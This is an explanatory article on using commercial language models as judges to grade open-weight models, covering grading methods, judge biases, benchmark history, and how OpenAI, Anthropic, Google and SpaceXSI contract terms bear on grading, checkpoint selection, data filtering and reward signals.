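# Using a commercial language model to grade open models: contract terms, reproducibility and research ethics

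## How a commercial model grades an open model's answers

A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces another text that follows on from it, such as the answer to a question. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Customers send prompts and get answers back, but never receive a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it under the licence the developer chooses.

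People who build or study open-weight models need to know how good the models' answers are. A short script can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with the key. An essay or a piece of medical advice has no such key, so for a long time a person had to read it. Since 2023, many researchers have used a commercial model instead. The commercial model is the hosted judge, and the model that wrote the answers is the candidate model. The judge often works from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Each verdict it returns may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. The research result then depends on someone else's product, and the provider's contract restricts some uses of the output.

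### One grading run

Suppose a university group wants to know which of two open-weight models, A and B, gives better answers. The group collects 500 prompts, runs both models on its own machines, and saves both answers to each prompt. So far it has not used a commercial service.

A script then writes the judge's instructions. A common starting point is the template that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* ("LLM" stands for large language model). The template tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and give a brief explanation before it decides. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The user's question and the two answers follow. For each prompt, the script randomly chooses which model's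 answer goes first and omits the models' names.

The script sends this text to the provider. The reply is a paragraph of comparison followed by the verdict, which the template requires as a letter in double square brackets. The script then extracts the verdict from the reply, a step called parsing. The baseline judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) takes the last bracketed letter, in case the judge wrote another while it was still comparing. Some replies don't follow the format. In one test, Zheng and colleagues saw no such failures from OpenAI's GPT-4, but up to 3.8% from the older GPT-3.5 and from Anthropic's Claude-v1. A group should decide beforehand how to handle these replies, because dropping them can bias the result if one candidate's answers cause more failures than the other's.

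The last step is to average the results. Say A wins 270 of the 500 comparisons, or 54%. The standard error of that share is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 500, or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 49.6% to 58.4%. Since 50% lies just inside the interval, the group can't rule out that the judge has no overall preference between the two models. The interval accounts only for chance in which 500 prompts the group picked, so it would be just as narrow if the judge were grading badly.

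### Scores, comparisons and answer keys

The university group uses pairwise comparison, asking the judge which of two answers it prefers. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, from 1 to 10 in the template of Zheng and colleagues. Pairwise comparison gets expensive as models are added because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading needs only one pass per model, but it can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes. A compromise is to compare every candidate with one fixed baseline model.

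Either method can fail when the judge can't solve the problem itself, and sometimes even when it can. Zheng and colleagues used a question that asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and judged the second candidate correct. When given the question alone, GPT-4 answered $280. The usual remedy is reference-guided grading, in which the judge's prompt includes a solution to check against. On ten math questions, each graded twice with the candidates' answers in opposite orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6. Showing it a solution it had generated separately, without seeing the candidates' answers, reduced it to 3.

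Many recent benchmarks divide grading into small items. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge marks each criterion true or false and adds a short justification that cites the relevant passage. All criteria count equally. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, GPT-5 applies human-prepared rubrics that award points for good content and deduct points for bad. The score is the net points as a percentage of the maximum.

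*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined how much grading depends on the rubric. The study had six model configurations both write and grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. With a full rubric, more capable judges gave nearly the same scores as weaker ones. When the experimenters cut back the rubric and also removed the official answer, reliability fell sharply, scores rose, and the judge's effort mattered again. The sample of questions is small, and many prompts, including the university group's, have no official answer to put into a rubric.

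### Position bias and verbosity bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, often first. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 for 24%.

Verbosity bias is the tendency to prefer a longer answer even when the extra length adds nothing. When a list was padded with reworded copies of its own items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found very little verbosity bias in any of 21 newer judges, though their position bias still ranged from almost nil to severe.

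The cautious way to deal with position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only when both verdicts agree. The university group's coin toss costs half as much, but it leaves the individual verdicts biased and spreads the bias evenly over the two models. Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of content on one prompt in five. The coin toss splits those 100 prompts about equally, so roughly 50 of A's 270 wins come from them. The other 220 come from the 400 prompts where the judge compared the answers, and A's share of those is 55%. Random order therefore favours neither model, but it moves the result closer to a draw.

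### From MT-Bench to the current leaderboards

Earlier researchers had tried language models as graders, but the practice took its current form with a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced two benchmarks. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to math. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The group tested open models from the beginning, including Vicuna-13B, which it had trained itself.

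To test GPT-4 as a judge, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures made the method respectable, but they exclude ties and comparisons where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which together account for about a third of the votes. With all votes counted, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, against 33% for guessing. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) put GPT-4-graded MT-Bench scores next to ratings from 42,000 human votes.

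AlpacaEval, from the same period, gave 805 fixed instructions to each candidate and to a baseline model. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo returned the probability that it preferred the candidate's answer, and the average of these probabilities was the candidate's win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because human graders had shown a similar preference for long answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could easily raise a model's rank by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

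Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. The range of the baseline's win rate narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some open-source models fell furthest in the corrected ranking. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the suspicion that open models had benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers.

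*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge compares each answer with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. The paper's headline correlation with human preference rankings is 98.6%, though the rank correlation in its main comparison of 20 models is 93.2%. The share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap is more useful to anyone comparing two similar models. It was 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 22.6% for MT-Bench.

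Hosted commercial models are still central to grading in late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that five of them, with 60% of the total weight, use commercial models for at least part of the grading. One is HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, which is a set of 2,500 expert questions (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checks each HLE-Diamond answer against the known one. The same model grades GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, for which it receives the task, the answer and a single criterion, but not the source document or the candidate's name. The index also includes open-weight models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Nvidia's Nemotron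 3.5 Super VL as the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 26.

### Why researchers choose a hosted judge

Grading by hand is slow. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of very different strength, and 10.4 minutes when one model had written both. At that pace, one person would need between 61 and 87 hours for the university group's 500 comparisons. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria and five attempts per task, so grading one candidate takes 6,375 verdicts.

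A hosted judge is also cheap and needs no extra hardware. If each judge prompt in the university group's run is about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the whole run sends one million tokens. At the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues give, those tokens cost $2.50 with GPT-5.4 or $5 with Claude Opus 4.6. The provider also charges for the judge's replies, and longer explanations cost more. *BLUEX v2* chose Sabiá-4, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, partly for its Portuguese and partly because the company provided credits for the evaluation.

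Accuracy also matters. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically generated rubrics, used GPT-5 mini for grading because it agreed well with human experts for its price. *PanCanBench* checked its judge on 40 held-out questions with 424 criteria, which two oncology fellows also graded independently. It compared the judge's agreement with each fellow to the fellows' agreement with each other. This is a fair standard because no grader can match both experts where they disagree.

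An average of this kind can still overstate how reliable a judge is on close comparisons, such as Models A and B at 54% to 46%, because it includes many easy cases. In the 2023 data, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans close to 100% of the time when one model was far better than the other and about 70% of the time when the two were close.

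## What the providers' contracts prohibit

The university group has to accept a provider's contract before its script can send any prompts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each include a competing-use clause, which forbids customers to use the service or its outputs to develop models or products that compete with the provider's own. The company that makes Grok, formerly xAI, has a wider ban on training. Which research projects could breach a contract depends on these differences in wording.

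### The competing-use clauses

OpenAI's Services Agreement covers businesses and developers, including anyone who uses its API (application programming interface), which grading scripts use to send prompts. Section 3.3(e) of the May 2025 version forbids customers from using output to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except under a "Permitted Exception". Output means whatever the service returns, so it includes a grading model's verdict and explanation.

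The exception has two parts. The first allows a customer to use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer does not distribute those models or make them commercially available to third parties. The second allows a customer to fine-tune or customise models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Both parts were already in the business terms that OpenAI (2023) published that November.

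The condition on distribution causes a problem for open-weight research. A laboratory may train a small classifier on GPT's grades to separate good answers from bad, and keep it for its own use. If the laboratory publishes the weights, it loses the exception. Publishing them doesn't in itself breach the contract, because section 3.3(e) covers only models that compete with OpenAI's products, but the laboratory then has to argue that its classifier doesn't compete with them.

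OpenAI has revised the agreement since May 2025. The version for US federal agencies, which the government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026, keeps OpenAI's clause and both parts of the exception unchanged. The general online version took effect on January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), an entry from a service that monitors companies' terms, records changes to five of its 215 sentences on June 13, 2026, but shows the new wording only to subscribers. A group that relies on the exception should therefore check section 3.3 and the definitions in the online version on the day it starts work.

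Section D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". The section gives the training of rival AI models as an example, introduced by the word "including". A separate clause on interpretation provides that this word does not limit what comes before it, so a rival product can fall under the ban even if nobody trains a model. Section D.4 also forbids customers to attempt this or to support a third party's attempt. The ban on support matters to an academic group or testing company that grades answers for a developer, because the developer may be building a rival even if the graders build nothing.

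Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, 2026, forbid customers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". The services include the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a browser tool for trying out models. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers competing models but not other competing products. It has no exception for private classifiers. The terms still had the March 23 effective date when ConductAtlas checked them on October 21, 2026.

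Grok's maker now contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Section 3.2 of its enterprise *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, forbids customers to use any output to train "foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless an order form, the document that records a purchase, expressly permits it. The clause applies whether or not the trained system competes with SpaceXSI. Read literally, it requires permission even to train a small classifier that sorts a laboratory's own files. It also forbids customers to let a third party do such training, so a group that plans to publish a dataset of Grok's verdicts should ask SpaceXSI first.

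An earlier enterprise edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* instead forbade customers to use any service to "help develop" a product or service similar to or competitive with xAI's. Grading a rival model during its development fits "help develop" more easily than "train". The October edition also binds customers to a separate Acceptable Use Policy, which SpaceXSI may update, so enterprise customers have two documents to check.

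| Provider and text | What the clause restricts | Forbidden purpose | Exceptions | Does the clause mention evaluation or benchmarking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Services Agreement, May 2025 (same clause in the federal edition of April 2026) | Use of outputs | Developing AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Classifiers and similar models that the customer doesn't distribute or sell; fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models | No |
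| Anthropic, Commercial Terms, undated | Access to the service | Building a competing product or service, including training competing models; supporting a third party that tries | Express approval by Anthropic, though the wording may apply this only to resale | No |
| Google, Gemini API terms, March 2026 | Use of the service | Developing models that compete with the service | None in the clause | No |
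| SpaceXSI, enterprise terms, October 2026 | Use of outputs | Training any AI system, competing or not | Express permission in an order form | No |

Owning the verdicts doesn't free the customer from these restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI assign their rights in the output to the customer, and Google does not claim ownership, but the customer has still promised not to use the output or the service in certain ways. Whether a court would enforce that promise is a separate question.

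The contracts neither expressly permit nor expressly ban evaluation. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, override the main agreement where the two conflict, but they don't settle the question either. The university group therefore has to interpret general words like "develop", "build" and "compete". These words clearly cover training a rival chatbot on a judge's explanations, but it is much harder to say whether they cover a published comparison of two existing models.

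### Consumer, business and reseller terms

The contract that applies to a model can depend on how the customer reaches it. Researchers who paste answers into a chat window have usually accepted consumer terms, while those who call the API have accepted business terms. Anthropic has separate consumer terms for its Claude.ai website. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) cover school and university teachers who use ChatGPT for Teachers, and exclude OpenAI's services for businesses and developers. A lecturer can't assume that the Services Agreement and its exception for classifiers apply to work done in one of these accounts.

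SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, also dated October 27, refer developers to the enterprise terms. They don't cover Grok on the social network X, because X has its own terms. According to ConductAtlas, the May 2026 consumer terms prohibited using the service or its output to develop competing "models or services", and separately prohibited "distilling model data". The October edition refers users to the Acceptable Use Policy for the list of prohibited uses.

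Buying through a cloud platform or a reseller can also change which contract applies. Google's Gemini API terms do not govern direct use of Google Cloud, which offers many of the same models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Two laboratories could therefore use the same Gemini model as a judge under different Google contracts.

The federal edition of OpenAI's agreement shows how much a large buyer can negotiate. It drops compulsory arbitration and requires both parties to sign any material change OpenAI makes, but it has the same competing-use clause as other customers' agreements.

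A university that wants certainty could seek written permission before it buys. Under OpenAI's agreement, an order form takes precedence over the main text, so the two sides could put a research permission there. Under SpaceXSI's terms, permission to train goes in the order form. A researcher who clicks through an online purchase page has no opportunity to add such permissions.

### Reverse engineering and data extraction

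All three competing-use contracts also forbid customers to reverse engineer the service. OpenAI's definition of reverse engineering includes "model extraction or stealing attacks", which use many queries to reconstruct a model. Anthropic forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate" its services. In May 2024, Google forbade attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. Its 2026 text is broader and covers reverse engineering, extraction or replication of any component, including the underlying data and the models' parameters.

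An ordinary grading run does none of this. It collects one verdict per request through the channel the provider sells for that purpose. Tests of position bias, like those of Zheng and colleagues, record how a judge behaves but do not copy it. Querying a judge at scale to build a substitute that scores the same way would be much closer to extraction, and would also raise the question of competing use.

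OpenAI separately bans extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". A script that calls the API complies with this clause, but one that scrapes answers from the ChatGPT website may not. The agreement also forbids customers from bypassing rate limits, which cap how fast they can send requests. Splitting a large grading run among several accounts to avoid a cap would therefore be a breach, even for harmless research.

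Another clause in Google's terms could apply to a judge that checks facts. Customers can switch on Grounding with Google Search, which lets Gemini draw on search results when it answers. Google defines the resulting responses as "Grounded Results" and forbids customers to "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" them. It also restricts storage to a few purposes, such as keeping a user's chat history. A verdict that Gemini reaches with the help of a search is a Grounded Result, so saving 500 verdicts and averaging them is hard to reconcile with these terms. The university group can avoid the problem by leaving the feature off and putting reference material in the prompt.

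OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI make customers responsible for having the rights to whatever they submit. In a grading run, this includes the benchmark questions, any official solutions and the candidate models' answers. The licence of a question set or an open-weight model may add other conditions.

### Supported countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access only in certain places. Section 16.12 of OpenAI's agreement prohibits customers and their users from accessing the service, or offering access to it, outside the countries and territories on a list that OpenAI may update. OpenAI can suspend the service if they do. Anthropic makes its policy on supported regions part of the contract and requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Google allows access only from an "available region".

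If one of the university group's co-authors works in a country that is not on OpenAI's list, they can still study the saved verdicts, because the clause concerns access to the service. But rerunning the judge from that country would breach the contract. Lending the co-author a login or an API key wouldn't help, because OpenAI forbids users to share login credentials and customers to transfer API keys to third parties. Some independent researchers therefore won't be able to repeat the grading run, even if they have the script and the money to pay for it.

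### Publication of results

The main contracts do not forbid customers from publishing the model's verdicts. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's own confidential information, so Anthropic must keep them secret, but researchers may release them, subject to the contract's other clauses.

OpenAI's publicity clause bars each party, without written permission, from putting the other's name on its "websites, media, or marketing materials" or making a public statement about their relationship. Read literally, this could cover a project page that credits OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. The heading, "No Publicity", and the reference to marketing suggest that OpenAI's concern is implied endorsement, and naming the judge model in a methods section does little to imply that. The agreement also incorporates a Sharing and Publication Policy, but the main text prevails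 if the two conflict.

The clearest restriction applies to preview models. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* cover models on Google Cloud that Google has not yet fully released. Unless Google permits more in writing, customers may use these products only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose the output to a third party. A group that grades its candidates with such a model could therefore be unable to release the verdicts. Google exempts a list of models when customers use them through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and the April 2026 list included Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone planning to use a preview model as a judge should check that list before the run.

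SpaceXSI's enterprise terms forbid customers from misrepresenting output as human work. A dataset that mixed Grok's verdicts with volunteers' votes under the label "human preferences" would break that rule. The consumer terms require users to obtain permission when they use output and to attribute it to the service, as its brand guidelines set out. This is another reason to do publishable research through a business account.

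### Changes to the terms

OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of a change to its terms that it judges, at its sole discretion, to materially affect the customer's rights or obligations. Other changes take effect when OpenAI posts them, and a customer accepts them by continuing to use the service. Customers who signed an order form before OpenAI notified them of a change are largely exempt from it. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them or gives notice, or immediately if it makes them because the law has changed. They don't apply retroactively.

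A provider's terms can easily change several times during a year-long project. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists 15 superseded versions of the Gemini API terms between May 2023 and October 2025, about one every two months, including two from the same month.

The date at the top of a contract isn't a reliable guide to its wording either. OpenAI's online agreement was still dated January 1, 2026 when ConductAtlas captured it on October 21, four months after the tracker detected the changes to five sentences. Researchers who want to show which terms they accepted should save the full text with the records of each grading run.

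### The Bath study of five providers

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the published terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected in November 2025. The team, from the University of Bath and Bath Spa University, first copied each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, into a table. It then checked the other four companies' terms against the table and added whatever Anthropic's lacked. Finally, it considered what the clauses meant for ordinary users and for researchers. The full table is public on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research materials.

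The overview groups the restrictions under 15 headings, such as child safety, misinformation and high-risk uses. Anthropic has terms under all 15, OpenAI under 13, Google under 10, DeepSeek under eight and xAI under seven. These counts measure how many of the topics a company's terms cover, not how strict the terms are. The overview also takes its headings from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, so a company that organises its rules differently can look more permissive than it is.

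DeepSeek, the only Chinese provider in the study, had a short, general and loosely organised list of prohibited uses. It was the only one of the five providers without specific requirements for high-stakes uses. It directs disputes to Hangzhou, while xAI directed them to Texas. Short terms may not help a researcher elsewhere, because they leave more to the company's interpretation.

Davidson and colleagues found that several kinds of legitimate research may conflict with the rules. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security or intelligence uses, but the team found no direct way to apply. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which affects a large part of computational social science. Psychologists often deceive participants who have consented to it or are debriefed afterwards, but terms against impersonation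 and deceptive techniques leave it unclear whether they may use a chatbot to do so. The rules would also prohibit research on how to bypass a model's safeguards, even though independent researchers need to know how easily this can be done.

These restrictions can apply to a grading run regardless of which model is being graded. For example, a group that uses a hosted model to score answers about crime prediction has to consider the provider's usage policy as well as its competing-use clause.

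The study says little about benchmarking itself. It notes that companies building their own AI systems may find it difficult to stay within the terms if they use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for benchmarking. It does not analyze the clauses that cause the difficulty, and none of the 15 headings in the overview concerns competing models. The team also acknowledges that its account reflects a single point in time, that it covers only five providers, and that interviews with affected researchers would be needed to confirm the effects it describes.

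Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms, modelled on existing academic licences for proprietary software and datasets. It would expressly permit genuine research, including research on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight. This would help a psychologist whose experiment involves deception more directly than it would help the university group, whose uncertainty comes from the competing-use clause. To resolve that uncertainty, the addendum would also have to permit researchers to grade open-weight models and publish the verdicts, even when those models compete with the provider's own products.

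## When grading a model counts as developing it

OpenAI's competing-use clause is the easiest to test against a grading run. A customer breaches it only if the verdict is an output, the customer uses the verdict to develop an AI model, and that model competes with OpenAI's products and services. Anthropic and Google restrict access to the service or use of it, so the condition about outputs doesn't apply to their clauses. SpaceXSI's ban on training applies whether or not the model competes.

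### Is a verdict an output?

OpenAI's definition of output covers whatever the service returns. A one-letter verdict meets it as well as an essay does.

The best counterargument is that no OpenAI model produced the 54% average, which the group's script calculated from 500 verdicts. A developer who reads that figure in a published paper has received nothing from OpenAI and may have no contract with the company. The group is in a weaker position, because it has promised not to use output for a forbidden purpose, and calculating an average from the verdicts uses output.

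Anthropic's clause forbids customers to access the service "to build" a competing product, so whether it applies seems to depend on their purpose when they send the prompts. Suppose the group grades models A and B for a paper, and a year later one of its students trains a chatbot on the saved verdicts. OpenAI's clause covers that later use, but under Anthropic's the group could argue that it had no such purpose when it sent the prompts. However, Anthropic's help page for customers, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, describes the restriction as a ban on using outputs to train competing models, which would cover the student's chatbot.

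### Does grading develop a model?

The clauses use "develop" and "build" without defining them. On a narrow reading, developing a model means making or changing it, just as a magazine that crash-tests a car already on sale has not developed the car. On a broad reading, development normally includes testing, as when the manufacturer's engineers run the same crash test on a prototype. The same 500 verdicts could therefore be allowed or forbidden depending on who uses them and when.

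OpenAI's two exceptions can be used to argue either that grading a model counts as developing it or that it doesn't. One exception allows customers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, which suggests that "develop" includes fine-tuning. Neither exception mentions evaluation. A researcher can argue that evaluation needed no exception because the clause never covered it. OpenAI can argue that the ban covers every contribution to a rival model except the two uses it exempted. The researcher's argument is stronger for an independent ranking, and OpenAI's is stronger for a developer's internal tests.

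Some companies have written wider bans. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft updates Services Agreement to prevent reverse engineering and data scraping*, an update to Microsoft's terms barred customers from using its AI services to "create, train, or improve (directly or indirectly)" any other AI service. If a developer learns from a judge's explanations that its model is weak at arithmetic, then adds arithmetic problems to the training data, that is indirect improvement, which Microsoft's wording plainly covers. The word "develop" in OpenAI's and Google's terms could cover it too, but those companies would have to argue that it does.

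A useful working test is whether different verdicts would have led to a different model. No contract contains this test, but researchers can usually apply it using their own records.

### Does a free university model compete with a paid service?

Suppose the university group trains its own general-purpose chatbot and gives away the weights. The best argument that the chatbot doesn't compete with OpenAI is that the university sells nothing, isn't seeking customers, and publishes the model so that others can study it. In *Fine tuning open source models with outputs from OpenAI's reasoning model*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user suggests that the ban can be read as applying to someone who sells a product in the same market as OpenAI, though this is not an official interpretation.

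The wording of the terms favours treating a capable chatbot as a competitor, even if it is free. OpenAI's clause covers models that compete with OpenAI and doesn't require the developer to be a business. A company that downloads the free chatbot may stop paying OpenAI, and if the licence allows commercial use, a hosting firm can sell access to it. Google names AI Studio, which people can use free of charge, as an example of a service that a customer's model might compete with, so a product evidently doesn't need a price to compete. OpenAI and Google also give away open-weight models of their own.

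A model's capabilities probably matter more than its cost. Nobody would replace GPT with a tiny model that a student trained to study how networks learn grammar. A chatbot that trails the commercial models but is good enough for many of their customers is a much harder case, and the word "compete" doesn't settle whether the clauses cover it. The clauses also don't specify when competition begins. A model that never leaves the university's computers takes no business from anyone, but the group may have trained it long before deciding whether to release it.

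Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) did not raise these questions because it forbade customers to develop any "machine learning models or related technology". Being non-commercial would not have exempted a university from that ban, nor does it exempt one from SpaceXSI's current ban on training.

Courts in many countries tend to read an unclear standard contract against the company that wrote it, which might help researchers. Anthropic tries to exclude that rule by stating in its terms that neither party counts as the drafter. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such provision.

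### Anthropic's help page

Anthropic's help page is more specific than its contract. It allows customers to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's own, and gives six examples:

- sentiment analysis
- content categorization
- summarization
- information extraction
- semantic search
- anomaly detection

Claude can do most of these jobs itself, so sharing a function with Claude evidently isn't enough to make a model a competitor. The page prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models designed for open-ended text generation. It makes no exception for free models or universities, so the group's chatbot would be prohibited.

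The same list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. To build a sentiment classifier from Claude's outputs, a developer would normally ask Claude to label several thousand reviews as positive or negative and then train the classifier to predict those labels. The labels are training targets, so the prohibition, read literally, rules out most of what the page has just allowed.

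There are two ways to reconcile the passages. The list follows a sentence about models that compete with Anthropic's, so perhaps each item applies only to competing models. Or "training targets" may mean passages of text that a new model learns to imitate, not short labels. The first explanation fits the page better. But the page opens with a broader statement that customers may not use the services "to train or develop AI models without our written permission", which doesn't mention competition.

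The page's legal weight is uncertain too. Anthropic's commercial terms make several policies part of the contract, but they don't mention this help page. A researcher can still cite the page as evidence of how Anthropic understands its terms. Anyone whose project depends on the permission for classifiers would be safer with written confirmation from Anthropic.

### Seven uses of the same verdicts

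The table applies these readings to seven uses, ordered roughly from safest to riskiest. It assumes that the graded model is a general-purpose chatbot that competes with the provider's models. In the row on open judges, the question is whether the judge itself competes. A reward signal is a clearer breach than the last two uses, but they rank as riskier because researchers can't take back released weights or data. "Probably" means that the wording favours an answer without settling it.

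| Use of the verdicts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider publishes a ranking | Allowed | Allowed, unless the work supports a developer's attempt to build a rival | Allowed | Allowed |
| A developer publishes a score for its finished model | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A developer chooses among training checkpoints | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear |
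| A developer filters training data | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden without permission |
| A developer uses verdicts as a reward signal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden without permission |
| A laboratory trains an open judge on verdicts and releases it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden without permission |
| A group publishes verdicts that others may train on | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Probably forbidden without permission |

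### Rankings and scores of finished models

The university group's original project ranked two models made by others. Both were finished before the judge graded any answers, so its verdicts couldn't change them. Developers may use the published ranking to improve their next versions, but they will be acting on public information. If a developer commissions the ranking to guide its work, Anthropic's ban on supporting third parties may apply.

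Grading can still breach the terms because of the type of account used. OpenAI's terms for teachers forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically". A lecturer who used such an account to run the grading script would break that rule, even if the ranking was otherwise harmless.

A developer that grades its own finished model, as Zheng and colleagues did with Vicuna-13B, is in a slightly weaker position. If the developer fixes the weights first and then publishes whatever score the judge gives, the score can't have shaped that model. OpenAI and Google could still object that the developer will use the results to plan the next version. Anthropic could also argue that final testing is part of building a product, because its clause covers building a competing "product or service". SpaceXSI's clause is the most permissive here because measuring a model doesn't train it.

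The developer's records could determine whether grading counts as development. Grading looks like measurement if the report was complete before work on the next version began, but like development if a spreadsheet links each low score to a planned change in the training data.

### Checkpoints and training data

During training, a laboratory regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Later checkpoints aren't always better, so the laboratory has to choose which one to release. Suppose it saves ten, has a hosted judge grade each on the same 500 prompts, and releases the one with the highest average grade.

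OpenAI's and Google's clauses probably cover using the judge's verdicts to choose which of the ten checkpoints to release. Choosing the best version of a product is an ordinary part of developing it, and with different verdicts the laboratory would have released a different model. The laboratory could argue that the judge contributed almost nothing, since all ten checkpoints existed before the grading, the verdicts changed no parameters, and a choice among ten options carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information from the judge into the released model. But the contracts set no minimum contribution. SpaceXSI's clause may not cover the choice, although its ban is the widest in other respects, because it refers to using output "to train" a system and the training was already over.

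Filtering takes place before training. A laboratory might start with 200,000 example conversations written by people, ask the judge to score each from 1 to 5, and keep only those that score 4 or 5. The new model doesn't learn to imitate the judge's words, because they never enter the training set, but the judge's scores determine which examples it learns from. Each decision to keep or discard an example carries up to one bit of information, so the whole filter can carry up to 200,000 bits. The laboratory would struggle to argue that it hasn't used the judge's output to develop the model.

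OpenAI's exception for private classifiers leaves a possible way around the ban. A laboratory could have GPT score 10,000 of the conversations, train a small classifier on those scores, and use the classifier to filter the rest. The exception allows the laboratory to train the classifier if it keeps the classifier to itself. The classifier's decisions aren't output under OpenAI's definition, because OpenAI's service didn't produce them, so on a literal reading the laboratory has complied. OpenAI could answer that the laboratory has still used GPT's scores, if indirectly, to develop a competing chatbot, and that the exception was never meant for that. The wording doesn't settle which view is right.

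### Verdicts as a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, something scores them, and the training program makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?" The candidate writes four answers, and the hosted judge scores them 9, 7, 4 and 4 out of 10. The average is 6, so the answers score +3, +1, −2 and −2 relative to it.

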